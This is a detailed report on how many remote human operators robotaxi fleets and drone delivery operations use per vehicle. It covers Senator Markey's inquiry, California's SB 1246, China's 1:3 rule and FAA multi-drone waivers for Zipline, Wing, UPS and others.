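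Tao Zhang of NIST, the US standards institute, raised this problem at a session on remote assistance and teleoperation. He said that a teleoperator may monitor several vehicles, but that two or more may need human intervention at the same time, and that such situations must be minimised. He also described the remote system as a safety backup for the vehicle, though most of the companies deny that it has this role.

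When an operator is driving, a person controls the car's movement, so the companies' main argument no longer fully applies and delay matters more. At 10 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so if the operator's picture is 0.3 seconds old, a cyclist appears more than a metre from their actual position relative to the car. Waymo gave this sensitivity to delay as its reason for not using remote driving. The speed limit makes serious injury less likely, and Tesla describes a "carefully validated safety envelope" around all remote commands, but the operator who hit the metal fence in 2025 was driving within the limit.

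### When the safe stop is in a traffic lane

Whether a car is safe without help depends on where it stops. A stationary robotaxi on a quiet street is about as dangerous as a double-parked van, but one that stops in its lane on a fast road to avoid a collision may cause another.

The risk grows the longer the car stands there. If 1,500 vehicles an hour use the lane, about four approach from behind in 10 seconds, and 250 in 10 minutes. Each has to brake or change lanes. How soon an agent answers depends partly on how many are free, so in this situation the ratio affects safety even though no agent ever steers or brakes.

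Rudin and colleagues also warn that stopping can itself be hazardous if a vehicle has to do it before asking for help, as when an autonomous truck needs advice at highway speed. They accept that operations centres are meant to keep fleets running efficiently, but caution that early versions may affect safety and that the boundary between efficiency and safety is poorly defined. They recommend treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks. MITRE produced the study with industry partners.

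Robotaxis sometimes stand in traffic for a long time. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* reports that a woman waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction before she called the police. This one driver's story doesn't establish whether the remote agents were busy, whether they had tried and failed to move the cars, or whether the cars had requested help at all. More agents would have helped only if the agents were busy.

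Moving out of the lane isn't always safe either. Waymo programs its cars to pull over after a collision to protect the passengers from the traffic behind them. An alert reaches the operators in about 100 milliseconds, but the car pulls over whether or not an operator confirms it. Cruise's car was also pulling over after a collision when it dragged the pedestrian, and Waymo doesn't explain in its letter how its cars check that nobody is underneath. If the cars had to wait for a person's confirmation, as Koopman has proposed, the wait would again depend on how many people were available.

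The companies expect remote staff to matter less as the cars improve. Senator Markey's office reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that a car with nobody at the wheel demands "far more rigorous remote assistance safeguards" than one with a human backup. They can both be right, because better software makes requests for help rarer, but a driverless car that gets stuck in a fast lane still has no one inside to move it.

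### When the car does not know it needs help

A car can ask for help only if it detects that it has a problem. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* calls the safety case for on-demand help "fundamentally broken" and says the industry uses it to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too soon. That motive is hard to prove, but Waymo's recalls in November 2026 show a gap in the safety case.

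Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes. The company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Rivers reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but California's DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers in the construction zones. The second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

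Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. They are evidence against the claim that the vehicle handles every urgent hazard itself. But they also support the companies' view that a ratio is a poor measure of safety. The official description of the freeway fault was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. When a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers a request for help, so having 700 agents waiting for requests instead of 70 would make no difference. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. A person watching the car's cameras might have noticed the cones in time, but Waymo doesn't employ its agents to monitor the cameras.

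## The critics' case: minimum staffing and public figures

The companies argue that they can be trusted to employ enough remote staff because a car that waits too long for help costs them money. Critics think this incentive is too weak. Senator Markey and the safety researcher Missy Cummings want companies to publish how often their cars need help. In California, unions and state senator Dave Cortese tried in 2026 to write a minimum number of operators into law. A company could meet either demand without meeting the other.

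### Who pays when staff run short

If an hour of an agent's time costs $30, keeping one more agent on duty day and night costs about $263,000 a year. A company that cuts the post saves that money at once, and on most days nobody notices. When a shortage matters, it mainly hurts people who never bought a ride, such as bus passengers or a fire engine crew stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, so much of the harm won't show up in customer complaints. Competition adds to the pressure to cut staff, since a company that keeps spare agents for bad days has to pay them every day.

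The critics' best evidence is the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which left Waymo's cars standing in the streets. *SB 1246* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of Cortese's bill, reports that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. SEIU California, the service workers' union that sponsored the bill, cited the blackout as proof that current arrangements were inadequate. The blackout doesn't show that Waymo is short of staff on ordinary days, but the critics want a minimum to cover exceptional days like this one.

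The union is also concerned about jobs, arguing that because driverless cars replace drivers in the United States, the new remote jobs should be there too. Its safety argument may still be right, but the union benefits from a high staffing minimum whether or not it prevents any harm, just as the companies benefit from having no minimum.

Critics sometimes misdescribe the work. In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, the Office of Senator Cortese promised to end "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". Waymo's agents answer occasional questions from the cars rather than monitoring them, and one person may be able to do that for 40 cars without being able to watch them all. For companies that work this way, the case for minimum staffing has to rest on how long cars and emergency crews wait for an answer.

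### Seven companies and fourteen questions

Markey sent 14 questions to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. He asked how many remote assistance sessions took place per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them a person's input changed the car's plan. He also asked for internal policies, including ratios of operators to vehicles. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's agents worked overseas.

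No company said how often its cars needed help. The table summarises the companies' letters and includes details that Senator Edward J. Markey's office obtained in follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Answer on the frequency of help | Where remote staff work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Texas, Pennsylvania | US |
| May Mobility | Changes constantly; confidential | Michigan | US |
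| Motional | Share of one type of request, but no rate | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | No figure; cites security, privacy and confidentiality | United States | US |
| Tesla | Left the question out; cites trade secrets | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | Falling per mile; number confidential | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine |
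| Zoox | No figure | United States | US |

May Mobility gave the most useful objection. It wrote that companies don't measure these sessions in a standard way, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". One company might count every signal a car sends, and another only those that an agent answers. That is a good reason for a regulator to define the measure before collecting the numbers, but a weaker reason for keeping them secret, because a common definition is unlikely to emerge while nobody publishes anything.

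Markey asked Waymo how many requests its cars made for remote help and what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan. Together, the two figures would have shown how many requests needed a person. Waymo objected that raw request counts reveal little about its software, but that doesn't address the second question.

Waymo's other reason was that detailed figures would show rivals its engineering progress and expansion plans. It gives the same reason for withholding its operator-to-vehicle ratios. Competitors could indeed use a monthly rate of requests to judge how good the software is, but not to copy it. Waymo adds that disclosure would create a national security risk, but doesn't explain how.

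Markey's office argues that if operators help the cars often, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention". Without the figures, nobody outside the companies knows how often they do. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret if it included checks for rubbish left on the seat by a passenger.

The investigation found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of agents have no US driving licence. Markey's office regards a US licence as basic proof that someone knows US road rules. Waymo says it trains its Philippine agents in those rules, tests them on each type of request and recertifies them every six months. A licence test mostly examines whether someone can drive, which these agents never do. A published test on American signs, school buses and emergency scenes would address Markey's concern more directly.

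On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the industry, and announced that the senator was drafting a bill. The bill would set standards for operators' location and qualifications, connection delay, and reporting, but the announcement did not list a minimum number of operators.

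### What Washington has done

NHTSA has since concentrated on the vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. In *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, Funk (2026) quotes NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, promising "strong enforcement oversight while we create performance requirements". Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Transportation Department has also told developers to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances.

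Rules on how the cars behave could make a staffing rule less necessary. If a car may not block a fire engine, the company has to prevent that with better software or more people, and the regulator doesn't have to choose which.

But the government is also approving vehicles that depend more on remote help once they stop. Funk reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years. A police officer can get into a stalled Waymo and drive it away. If the car has no steering wheel, someone has to move it remotely, push it or tow it.

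Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January 2026, before his investigation began. It would require companies to report their mileage, injuries to people outside the vehicle and unplanned stoppages (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Stoppages are in some ways a better measure than requests for remote help, because they count the times a car caused problems for others, and bystanders can check them.

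The SELF DRIVE Act, which House members introduced in February, could work against the critics. *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, examined a version of the bill that would override state and local laws on driverless vehicles. If Congress passed that version, it might void a state's staffing minimum, though the committee called passage speculative.

### China's minimum of one operator for three taxis

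China's Ministry of Transport set the best-known legal minimum in December 2023, in trial guidelines on the safe use of automated vehicles for transport services. Under the guidelines, a company may use a remote safety operator instead of one on board a fully automated taxi only in a designated area and with the city government's consent. It must then provide at least one remote operator for every three vehicles.

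The guidelines present this as a safety measure. The newsletter The AV Market Strategist, in a passage reproduced by Human Progress, adds a political motive, which is that millions of taxi drivers could lose work. A company running 300 taxis around the clock needs 100 remote operators on duty, or about 420 on the payroll at 4.2 people per position. The same taxis with human drivers would need about 1,260. At 1:3, automation therefore removes only two-thirds of the driving jobs, before counting any new jobs in maintenance or software.

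According to the newsletter, the requirement has since loosened. The robotaxi company Pony.ai said on its first-quarter 2025 earnings call that it had reached 1:20 and aimed for 1:30 by the end of that year. For 300 taxis, those ratios mean 15 and 10 operators on duty instead of 100.

At 1:20, Pony.ai had nearly seven times as many cars per operator as the guidelines allow. Either local authorities had agreed to an exception, or the company was counting something else, such as the number of cars its system lets one person handle. Investors also like a high number of cars per operator, so a company has little reason to count conservatively on an earnings call.

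The loosening fits the companies' argument that staffing needs fall as software improves. But when the law starts with a strict number, a company that wants fewer operators must ask, and the regulator can demand evidence before agreeing. Where the law sets no number, a company can cut staff without telling anyone, and the regulator has to discover the problem before it can object.

### How California dropped its ratio

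Cortese's bill, SB 1246, began with the same 1:3 ratio as China's guidelines. The March 2026 version required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger robotaxis "at all times", with a $5,000 civil penalty for a violation. The California Legislature's *SB 1246*, another analysis of the bill, records an amendment that changed the ratio to 1:5. The state Senate passed the bill in May by 27 votes to 9.

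Doubling Waymo's remote staff would be cheap, but the bill required a far larger increase. Waymo had 70 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A ratio of 1:3 would require 1,000, and 1:5 would require 600. At $30 an hour and 400,000 rides a week, remote staff would cost about $12.60 a ride at 1:3 or $7.56 at 1:5, up from 88 cents. If the ratio applied only to the roughly 1,600 cars under way at an average moment, 1:5 would require 320 people, at about $4 a ride.

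Most of those people would have little to do. If Waymo's 70 agents kept up with demand in February, each covering 43 cars on average, then the average car needed at most 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour. At 1:5, agents would be busy for at most seven minutes an hour. Critics could fairly reply that the other 53 minutes are the reserve for a blackout, just as firefighters spend much of a shift waiting. But that argument requires evidence about how large a reserve a blackout requires, and nobody derived 1:3 or 1:5 from such evidence.

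The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that the ratio treats remote drivers and remote assistants alike and ignores how often the cars need help. A remote driver can move only one car at a time, so a 1:5 ratio might provide too few drivers if many cars needed moving at once. The same ratio requires far more assistants than necessary when they can answer a question in seconds.

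A fixed staffing minimum also removes one reason to improve the software. A company that halved its cars' requests for help would still have to employ 600 people. It would have other reasons to improve, such as faster trips, but it could no longer pay for better engineering with savings on remote staff. If it could afford either the engineering or the required staff but not both, the law would oblige it to hire the staff.

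The Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis in June recommended removing the ratio. It called the $5,000 penalty too burdensome for a new industry and recommended first seeing how a new limit on answering emergency calls worked. It also cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people performed best when supervising five vehicles and could cope with up to nine for short periods. The committee read this as support for 1:5, but also as evidence that higher ratios could be safe. But Bogg and Birrell studied people watching vehicles continuously, so their findings are weak evidence about agents who wait in a pool for requests.

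By July the bill no longer contained the ratio, but it still contained a duty that the March version had set alongside it. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) describes this duty as requiring companies to ensure, through staffing, that remote personnel could "immediately respond to all calls and incidents". Taken literally, the duty was stricter than either ratio. If 1,000 cars called at once, a 1:5 ratio would provide 200 people to answer them, but responding immediately to every call would take 1,000.

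The bill became law on 30 September, and its main provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. The official digest of the final text, in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), mentions neither a ratio nor the duty of immediate remote response. According to the digest, companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That wording seems to concern data links more than staffing. A company could have enough bandwidth to show camera video from 200 cars at once but only 30 agents to watch it.

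Remote drivers will have to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The digest does not apply these requirements to remote assistants, so Waymo can probably keep its agents in the Philippines. Companies must also send a local technician immediately after a crash or when emergency officials ask for one.

### Duties without a number

California's rules already set a time limit for remote help to emergency officials. Since July 2026, a company must answer their calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must understand the vehicle's situation. An official standing next to a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through its voice link. The rule targets the 53-minute wait and leaves the company to decide how many staff it needs. A fire crew can check compliance by timing the response.

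However, the limit applies only to the emergency line. Agents may take longer to answer passengers' calls and cars' requests for help, and a company short of staff could meet the limit by moving agents from those queues to the emergency line.

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also respond to understaffing without specifying a ratio. Its April 2026 rules let it reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. The DMV can address understaffing this way only if it learns that agents are responding late. If a company has 30 agents for 900 cars and they cannot answer in time, cutting the fleet to 600 changes the ratio from 1:30 to 1:20 without new hires.

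Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the vehicle's driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside. When the vehicle reports a problem it cannot solve, the supervisor assesses the manoeuvre it proposes and decides whether to approve it. If the vehicle has brought itself to a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once and take any steps needed for traffic safety. The law doesn't require continuous watching and sets no limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor. But a supervisor with two stopped vehicles must respond to both immediately, so a company that assigns too many vehicles to each supervisor risks breaking the law through delay.

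Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed company, the operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with nobody on board who could take over. The act contains no ratio and leaves detailed requirements to regulations. Because the duty includes detection, an operator could not defend itself simply by showing that it received no request for help. This matters because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not send a request.

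These duties adapt to improving software better than a quota does, and they are closer to what the public needs, which is a prompt and competent response. But a company that is short of staff breaches a ratio on the first day, while it may not breach a duty to respond until something has gone wrong, such as a fire engine getting stuck behind one of its cars.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose a company says it keeps one operator on duty for every 20 cars. A journalist checking this can estimate the number of cars from permits, recall notices and mileage reports, but will find the operators much harder to count.

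Robotaxi companies send California's utilities commission quarterly data on matters such as pick-up points, mileage and wheelchair access. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's summary of those reports lists no data on remote staff. Nuro told Markey that the DMV reviews the company's California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits. But a list of names would not show how many assistants are on shift at a given time or how many work in other states.

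Federal crash reports can show what remote staff did in a particular crash. Waymo and Zoox don't ask NHTSA to keep their narratives confidential, and Zoox says its reports would mention any involvement by its remote staff. The Assembly Committee on Transportation counted 927 crashes reported by companies in the year before its June hearing. The reports don't cover incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking a junction for an hour while its request for remote help waits in a queue.

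California's newer data will cover some of those incidents. Companies must now report when their vehicles become immobilised, and from July 2028 they must send the DMV quarterly data on how they respond to obstructions, emergencies and failures across the fleet. The DMV will publish summary statistics, from which the journalist could see whether cars were blocking streets more often. She couldn't tell whether the cause was a shortage of agents or a fault no agent could have fixed.

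An auditor can see more than the public can. In 2025 the German certification company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's remote assistance programme. Waymo says the auditors spent several days at one of its centres, observed training and daily operations, and checked whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They concluded that Waymo followed the best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body.

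The audit is the strongest outside check that any of the seven companies described to Markey. It supports Waymo's statement that its agents don't drive. But Aurora says it led the effort to create the consortium's definitions, so the industry largely wrote the standard that TÜV SÜD applied. Waymo also mentions no test in its summary of whether enough agents were on duty or how long cars waited. An audit can confirm that a company trains its agents properly even if the company has too few.

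The records for a better audit already exist. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and its system removes agents from the pool when they log out. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens its software, and links each session to that specialist. With access to such logs, an auditor could count how many people were available each hour, compare this with the number of cars in service, and find the longest waits. The company could publish the results without revealing how its software works.

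### Meeting a quota on paper

A company required to have more remote assistants might find it cheaper to reclassify existing staff than to hire. Suppose a company runs 300 robotaxis under a 1:5 rule, so it needs 60 assistants on duty. It has 15 assistants, 25 people who answer passengers' calls, 10 who handle crashes and 10 who check whether cars are clean. If it gives the other 45 a short course and access to the assistance software, it can count all 60 as remote assistants. When 30 cars get stuck, the original 15 may still be the only ones who can help with a difficult case.

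The July version of SB 1246 defines a remote assistant partly as someone who "is able to" give a vehicle information, advice or new goals. Someone who had that ability but spent the whole shift talking to passengers could have met the definition and counted toward a staffing quota. To exclude such people, a quota would need to count only those certified for the relevant type of request and free to take it.

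Job titles already vary between companies. Zoox has "tacticians", and Motional told Markey that it doesn't use remote assistance operators but has agents who provide "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Nothing suggests that either company chose its terms to avoid a rule, but the variation shows why a law should define the job by what the person does.

Rules on location and licences create the opposite incentive. California's new law applies them to remote drivers, so a company would benefit from calling its drivers assistants. The July version of the bill defined remote driving by real-time control of steering, braking and acceleration, which would cover a Tesla operator who takes over a stopped car. Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify, because the agent prompts the car to move at a fixed steering angle but doesn't steer it continuously.

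A company can also change the number of cars it counts. If the rule covers only cars in passenger service, it might exclude an empty car driving to a charger, even though that car can block a street too. Counting every car the company owns would include these empty cars, but would also require staff for cars in the workshop.

When a company uses one pool of remote agents for several states, the same agents can be counted more than once. Suppose 200 agents serve 1,000 cars in California and 1,000 in Texas. If each state compares all 200 agents with only its own cars, both find a ratio of 1:5, but the true ratio is 1:10. To prevent this, a state would have to obtain the company's figures for the whole country or require it to reserve agents for that state's cars, which would lose the flexibility of a pool.

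## FAA waivers that let one pilot fly several drones

Before the FAA lets one pilot fly several drones at once, it examines the specific drones, software, crew and location involved. If it approves the operation, it sets a maximum number of drones per pilot, along with many other conditions. The company must also keep a list of its pilots by name and its drones by registration number, and show both to inspectors on request. The FAA can therefore check this ratio far more easily than an outsider can count a robotaxi company's agents.

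### The default of one drone per pilot

Part 107 is the FAA's ordinary rulebook for drones under 55 pounds. By default, 14 CFR 107.35 limits each pilot to one drone. The same limit applies to a visual observer, who watches the airspace for the pilot from the ground. Section 107.31 requires the drone to stay within sight.

A company can apply for a waiver that exempts it from specific sections of Part 107 if it meets listed conditions. The rest of Part 107 still applies. The company can't transfer the waiver, and the FAA can cancel it at any time.

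A company that delivers for pay beyond the pilot's sight also needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135, whose rules also apply to charter airlines. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, applicants go through five phases of certification and must also get an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Some exemptions are necessary because rules written for aeroplanes don't suit drones. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) exempts UPS Flight Forward, a subsidiary of the parcel company, from a rule that keeps aircraft 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle in congested areas. UPS's drones fly at about 275 feet.

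Heavier drones fall outside Part 107. In a petition that the FAA (2024) summarised, the agricultural drone company Hylio asked permission for one pilot to fly three of its large drones at night, within sight but without an observer.

### Zipline's waiver for ten drones

The delivery company Zipline received a waiver in November 2025 that lets one pilot fly up to 10 drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline contains 31 provisions, one of which sets the limit of 10. The FAA states that the operation "can be conducted safely" because Zipline has established adequate safeguards against its risks, and that following all the provisions achieves the required level of safety. Breaking any provision violates the waiver, so a pilot flying eight drones without an observer would violate it despite staying under the limit.

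Zipline must have enough observers to watch the airspace continuously for at least two miles around every drone in flight. The observers must spot other aircraft before they enter the operating area, and stay in touch with the pilot over a two-way line that leaves the pilot's hands free. If the line fails, the flights must stop. When the ten drones stay close together, one or two observers may be enough. If the drones are so far apart that no observer can cover two of them, Zipline needs ten observers and a pilot, or eleven people for ten drones. The permitted ratio of pilots to drones is 1:10 in both cases.

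The pilot may fly several drones at once only where access is restricted to people taking part in the operation. The waiver names two sites in California, one on a ranch road near Half Moon Bay and the other a circle with a radius of four nautical miles near Esparto. The pilot must also be inside the operating area, so the waiver doesn't allow a remote centre in another state.

Each drone must carry an independent flight termination system, which lets it recover safely inside the area if its command and control system fails. Zipline has to check this system before every flight and ensure that a fault in one drone can't interfere with the others. The drones follow preprogrammed routes inside a geofence, a boundary that their software keeps them from crossing.

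The waiver doesn't allow flights that carry another person's property for payment. Zipline therefore needs a different approval for its paid deliveries, and the 1:10 ratio doesn't show how many drones its delivery pilots oversee.

Zipline's training must match how pilots will fly under the waiver, but training flights have to follow the ordinary Part 107 rules, which limit a pilot to one drone at a time, kept within sight. Pilots can't practise with ten real drones before doing so on the job, so Zipline presumably has to teach that skill some other way, such as in a simulator.

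### Ten drones without the conditions

Suppose a company copied only the number from Zipline's waiver and let a pilot in an office fly ten drones over a suburb with no observers.

A light aircraft approaching at 120 mph covers two miles in one minute. Under the waiver, an observer who sees it at two miles can alert the pilot immediately, and once it enters the operating area, all the drones must stop flying as soon as they safely can. If the pilot has to instruct ten drones separately, a minute allows six seconds for each. Without an observer, the pilot first has to notice the aircraft on a screen, and any delay leaves less time to instruct the drones. The aircraft may not appear on the screen if it isn't broadcasting its position.

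If a drone's control system fails at one of Zipline's sites, the independent system takes over in an area closed to outsiders, and the pilot can keep watching the other nine. Over the suburb, without either safeguard, a drone weighing up to 55 pounds could come down on a street, and the pilot would have to choose between dealing with it and watching the rest.

The waiver gives no reason for choosing 10 drones and doesn't present that number as the measured limit of a pilot's attention. It repeatedly refers to the system "as described in the waiver application", which suggests that the number reflects what Zipline asked for and could support.

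The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, allows ten times as many drones per pilot, 100, and is in force from September 2025 to September 2029. It also requires observers and independent flight termination, and prohibits carrying anything for pay beyond the pilot's sight. But it doesn't confine flights with several drones to restricted areas, and it lets Wing's drones fly over people and moving vehicles, except open-air crowds.

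The waiver for 10 drones has stricter conditions than the waiver that allows more, so the ratio alone does not measure risk. Weight may explain some of the difference. Wing's standard drone weighs about 12 pounds, while Zipline's waiver allows almost 55, and a heavier drone can do more harm if it falls, regardless of how many others the pilot is flying.

Wing also held a short-term waiver for 50 drones per pilot in the summer of 2025. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for that operation did restrict access to the area, and it kept the drones below 200 feet unless Wing filed a notice warning other pilots. The waiver for 100 drones has a higher limit because it covers a different operation, not because Wing's pilots became more attentive.

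### From three drones per pilot to a hundred

Matternet, a Californian drone maker, first applied to fly three drones per pilot. Two years later, in 2023, it received permission for 20, according to DroneDJ's *One pilot for 20 delivery drones*. The waiver covered only the company's test site in Pittsburg, California, and required an observer. Matternet's chief executive credited the approval to two years of data from the site.

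He also said that 20 drones per pilot was the target in the company's cost models. McKinsey had calculated that a delivery at that ratio would cost about $1.50 to $2, roughly the same per package as an electric car delivering five packages on one trip. A Federal Register (2022) notice on Amazon's earlier MK27-2 drone and an FAA (2024) notice on Wing's Hummingbird also describe up to 20 aircraft per pilot. The companies therefore seem to have been aiming for a ratio that made deliveries affordable, and the FAA had to judge whether their systems could support it safely.

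UPS Flight Forward started with one pilot per drone. Its 2023 exemption let it move its pilots to a centre in Kentucky to fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. At first this could increase the staff. In UPS's example, a route with one pilot and two observers on site would need three observers once the pilot left, raising the crew for one drone from three people to four. UPS planned to replace observers with radar on some routes, but would still need ground crew to inspect and load the drones, initially two per pilot.

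Wing's current delivery ratio is much higher. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), a company presentation to a regional meeting of the UN aviation agency ICAO, gives a limit of 32 aircraft and six launch sites per pilot for Wing's Part 135 operations in the United States. Both limits apply at once, so a pilot with four drones flying from each site reaches the six-site limit with only 24 in the air, while a pilot with eight flying from each reaches the 32-aircraft limit with four sites. The limit on sites may exist because the pilot has to follow the weather and air traffic at each one.

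In Australia, according to the same presentation, a Wing pilot may fly 50 aircraft with no limit on launch sites. Wing holds that permission under an operator's certificate from the Australian regulator. A pilot in Queensland can't attend to half again as many drones as a pilot in Texas, so the higher limit must have another cause, such as the airspace, the details of the approved system or how cautious each regulator is.

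Police drones have a much lower ratio. In September 2025 the FAA let each Las Vegas police pilot oversee up to four Skydio drones, and the New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. Twelve more agencies received approvals in March, according to *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, an announcement by two Skydio managers (Player and Stoltz, 2026). These approvals build on rules that keep the drones low, typically below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where other aircraft rarely fly. DroneXL (2026) noted that Skydio did not publish the conditions of each waiver.

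A police pilot watches live video of an emergency and may take manual control, while a delivery pilot mostly waits for something to go wrong. A police drone also can't follow a route that the company checked in advance, because nobody knows where the next call will come from. Given these differences, Skydio's limit of four drones, compared with Wing's 32, doesn't mean that Skydio's drones fly less reliably.

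Drone light shows far exceed these figures. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, examined a case in which one pilot in command reported on a show with 500 drones over a lake. The drones in such a show take off from a single grid and fly a programme written in advance.

| Company and date | Drones per pilot | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Matternet, 2023 | 20 | One test site, with an observer |
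| UPS Flight Forward, 2023 | 1 at first | Paid deliveries from a remote centre, with observers or radar |
| Wing, May 2025 | 50 | Restricted area, low altitude |
| Wing, September 2025 | 100 | Observers; no paid carriage beyond sight |
| Zipline, November 2025 | 10 | Two sites, observers, restricted area, no paid carriage |
| Skydio's customers, 2025–26 | 4 | Low altitude or close to structures |
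| Wing in the US, stated in May 2026 | 32 | Air carrier rules; up to six launch sites |
| Wing in Australia, stated in May 2026 | 50 | No limit on launch sites |

### Zipline's and Amazon's paid deliveries

Zipline appears to have a far higher limit for its deliveries than its waiver sets for the California sites. In slides for the same ICAO meeting, Zipline (2026) lists a 1:100 ratio among the key approvals behind its commercial launches in Arkansas and Texas, but it doesn't identify the FAA document or its conditions. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reported that in 2023 the FAA gave the company a Part 135 exemption for deliveries without observers around Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas. The exemption was due to expire in September 2025, so today's flights must rely on a later approval.

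Zipline may seldom approach the limit of 100 drones per pilot. The slides list 3,000 deliveries a day worldwide. DroneLife's *Zipline U.S. Expansion Adds Cleveland Clinic Home Delivery and Austin Launch* (2026) puts about 70% of the company's flights in the United States, or about 2,100 a day. If each flight lasts 20 minutes and the service runs 14 hours a day, an average of 50 drones are in the air nationwide. One pilot could cover them all without exceeding 1:100, though Zipline presumably has several on duty.

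Amazon has not published a current drone-to-pilot ratio for its MK30. The figure of 20 per pilot was for the earlier MK27-2, and the approvals for the MK30 may differ. The best public clue is the size of Amazon's hubs. An operations manager in Baton Rouge said that her hub holds 20 drones and can fly 10 at once, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026). A pilot covering only that hub would oversee at most 10 drones in the air, while a pilot covering two such hubs could oversee up to 20. Amazon's statements do not show which figure is closer to the actual ratio.

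Amazon says that no one monitors a live camera feed from its drones, Retail Insight Network reported. Software assigns each flight, plans its route and keeps it apart from the others, according to the FAA's *Biological Resources and Agency Consultation*, a document on Amazon's plans for Kansas City. The drone then flies a path fixed before take-off.

### What the FAA asks for before it agrees

UPS's exemption gives the most detailed public account of the evidence. UPS wanted to replace observers with radar, and in June 2023 the FAA asked for its risk assessment and the radar's test results. UPS supplied both within three weeks. It had first tested whether the radar could detect and track other aircraft accurately enough. It then connected the radar to the pilot's display and timed the whole system, including the crew's communications. Finally, it tested whether pilots using the display could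 manoeuvre the drone out of the way in time.

Amazon went through a similar process. Amazon says it submitted information on the design, operation and maintenance of its collision avoidance system, then flew drones in front of FAA inspectors near real aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot air balloon. Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reported that remote pilots would oversee the drones in place of observers, while the system would handle most of the collision avoidance.

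This evidence shows more about whether a machine can detect an aircraft than about how many machines a person can oversee. UPS was starting at 1:1, so it didn't need to prove that a pilot could handle ten. Player and Stoltz write that the FAA also asks applicants who want several drones per pilot how one person can supervise them without reducing safety. Skydio answered that its software does most of the flying and handles low batteries and lost connections on its own. That is a plausible reason for allowing more than one drone, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be four, and the company published no measurements of its pilots' workload. Experiments on drone pilots address the limit more directly.

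Outsiders often can't assess the evidence. The Air Line Pilots Association objected to UPS's request, arguing that the public couldn't tell whether the company had reduced the risks enough because the radar test results were confidential. The FAA replied that it had reviewed everything, including the proprietary data. The public therefore has to trust the agency's judgment, much as it has to trust Waymo about its requests for help, though in UPS's case the FAA had seen the test data before it gave permission.

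An approval can also make the next one easier. When Wing asked for an exemption, the FAA found its reasons similar in all material respects to those it had already accepted from UPS, and granted the exemption with some changed conditions, according to Revolution.Aero's *Wing granted BVLOS authorisation by FAA*. The FAA went further for police drones and created a streamlined process, through which twelve agencies got approval in one month. DroneXL takes this as a sign that the FAA now regards the arrangement as repeatable. The faster process saves police departments a long wait, but it weakens the claim that the FAA examines each operation in its own setting, because the agency is unlikely to have studied twelve cities as closely as it studied UPS's radar.

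### What a pilot can do without a joystick

A Wing pilot has no joystick but remains responsible for every flight. Wing's 100-drone waiver requires the control station to show each drone's position, altitude, speed, direction, battery condition and signal strength. The station must also alert the pilot if a drone loses its connection, leaves its geofence, performs badly or comes near an intruding aircraft. It must have automatic emergency actions, such as holding position, descending or returning to the launch site. The pilot must still be able to act in time to give way to other aircraft.

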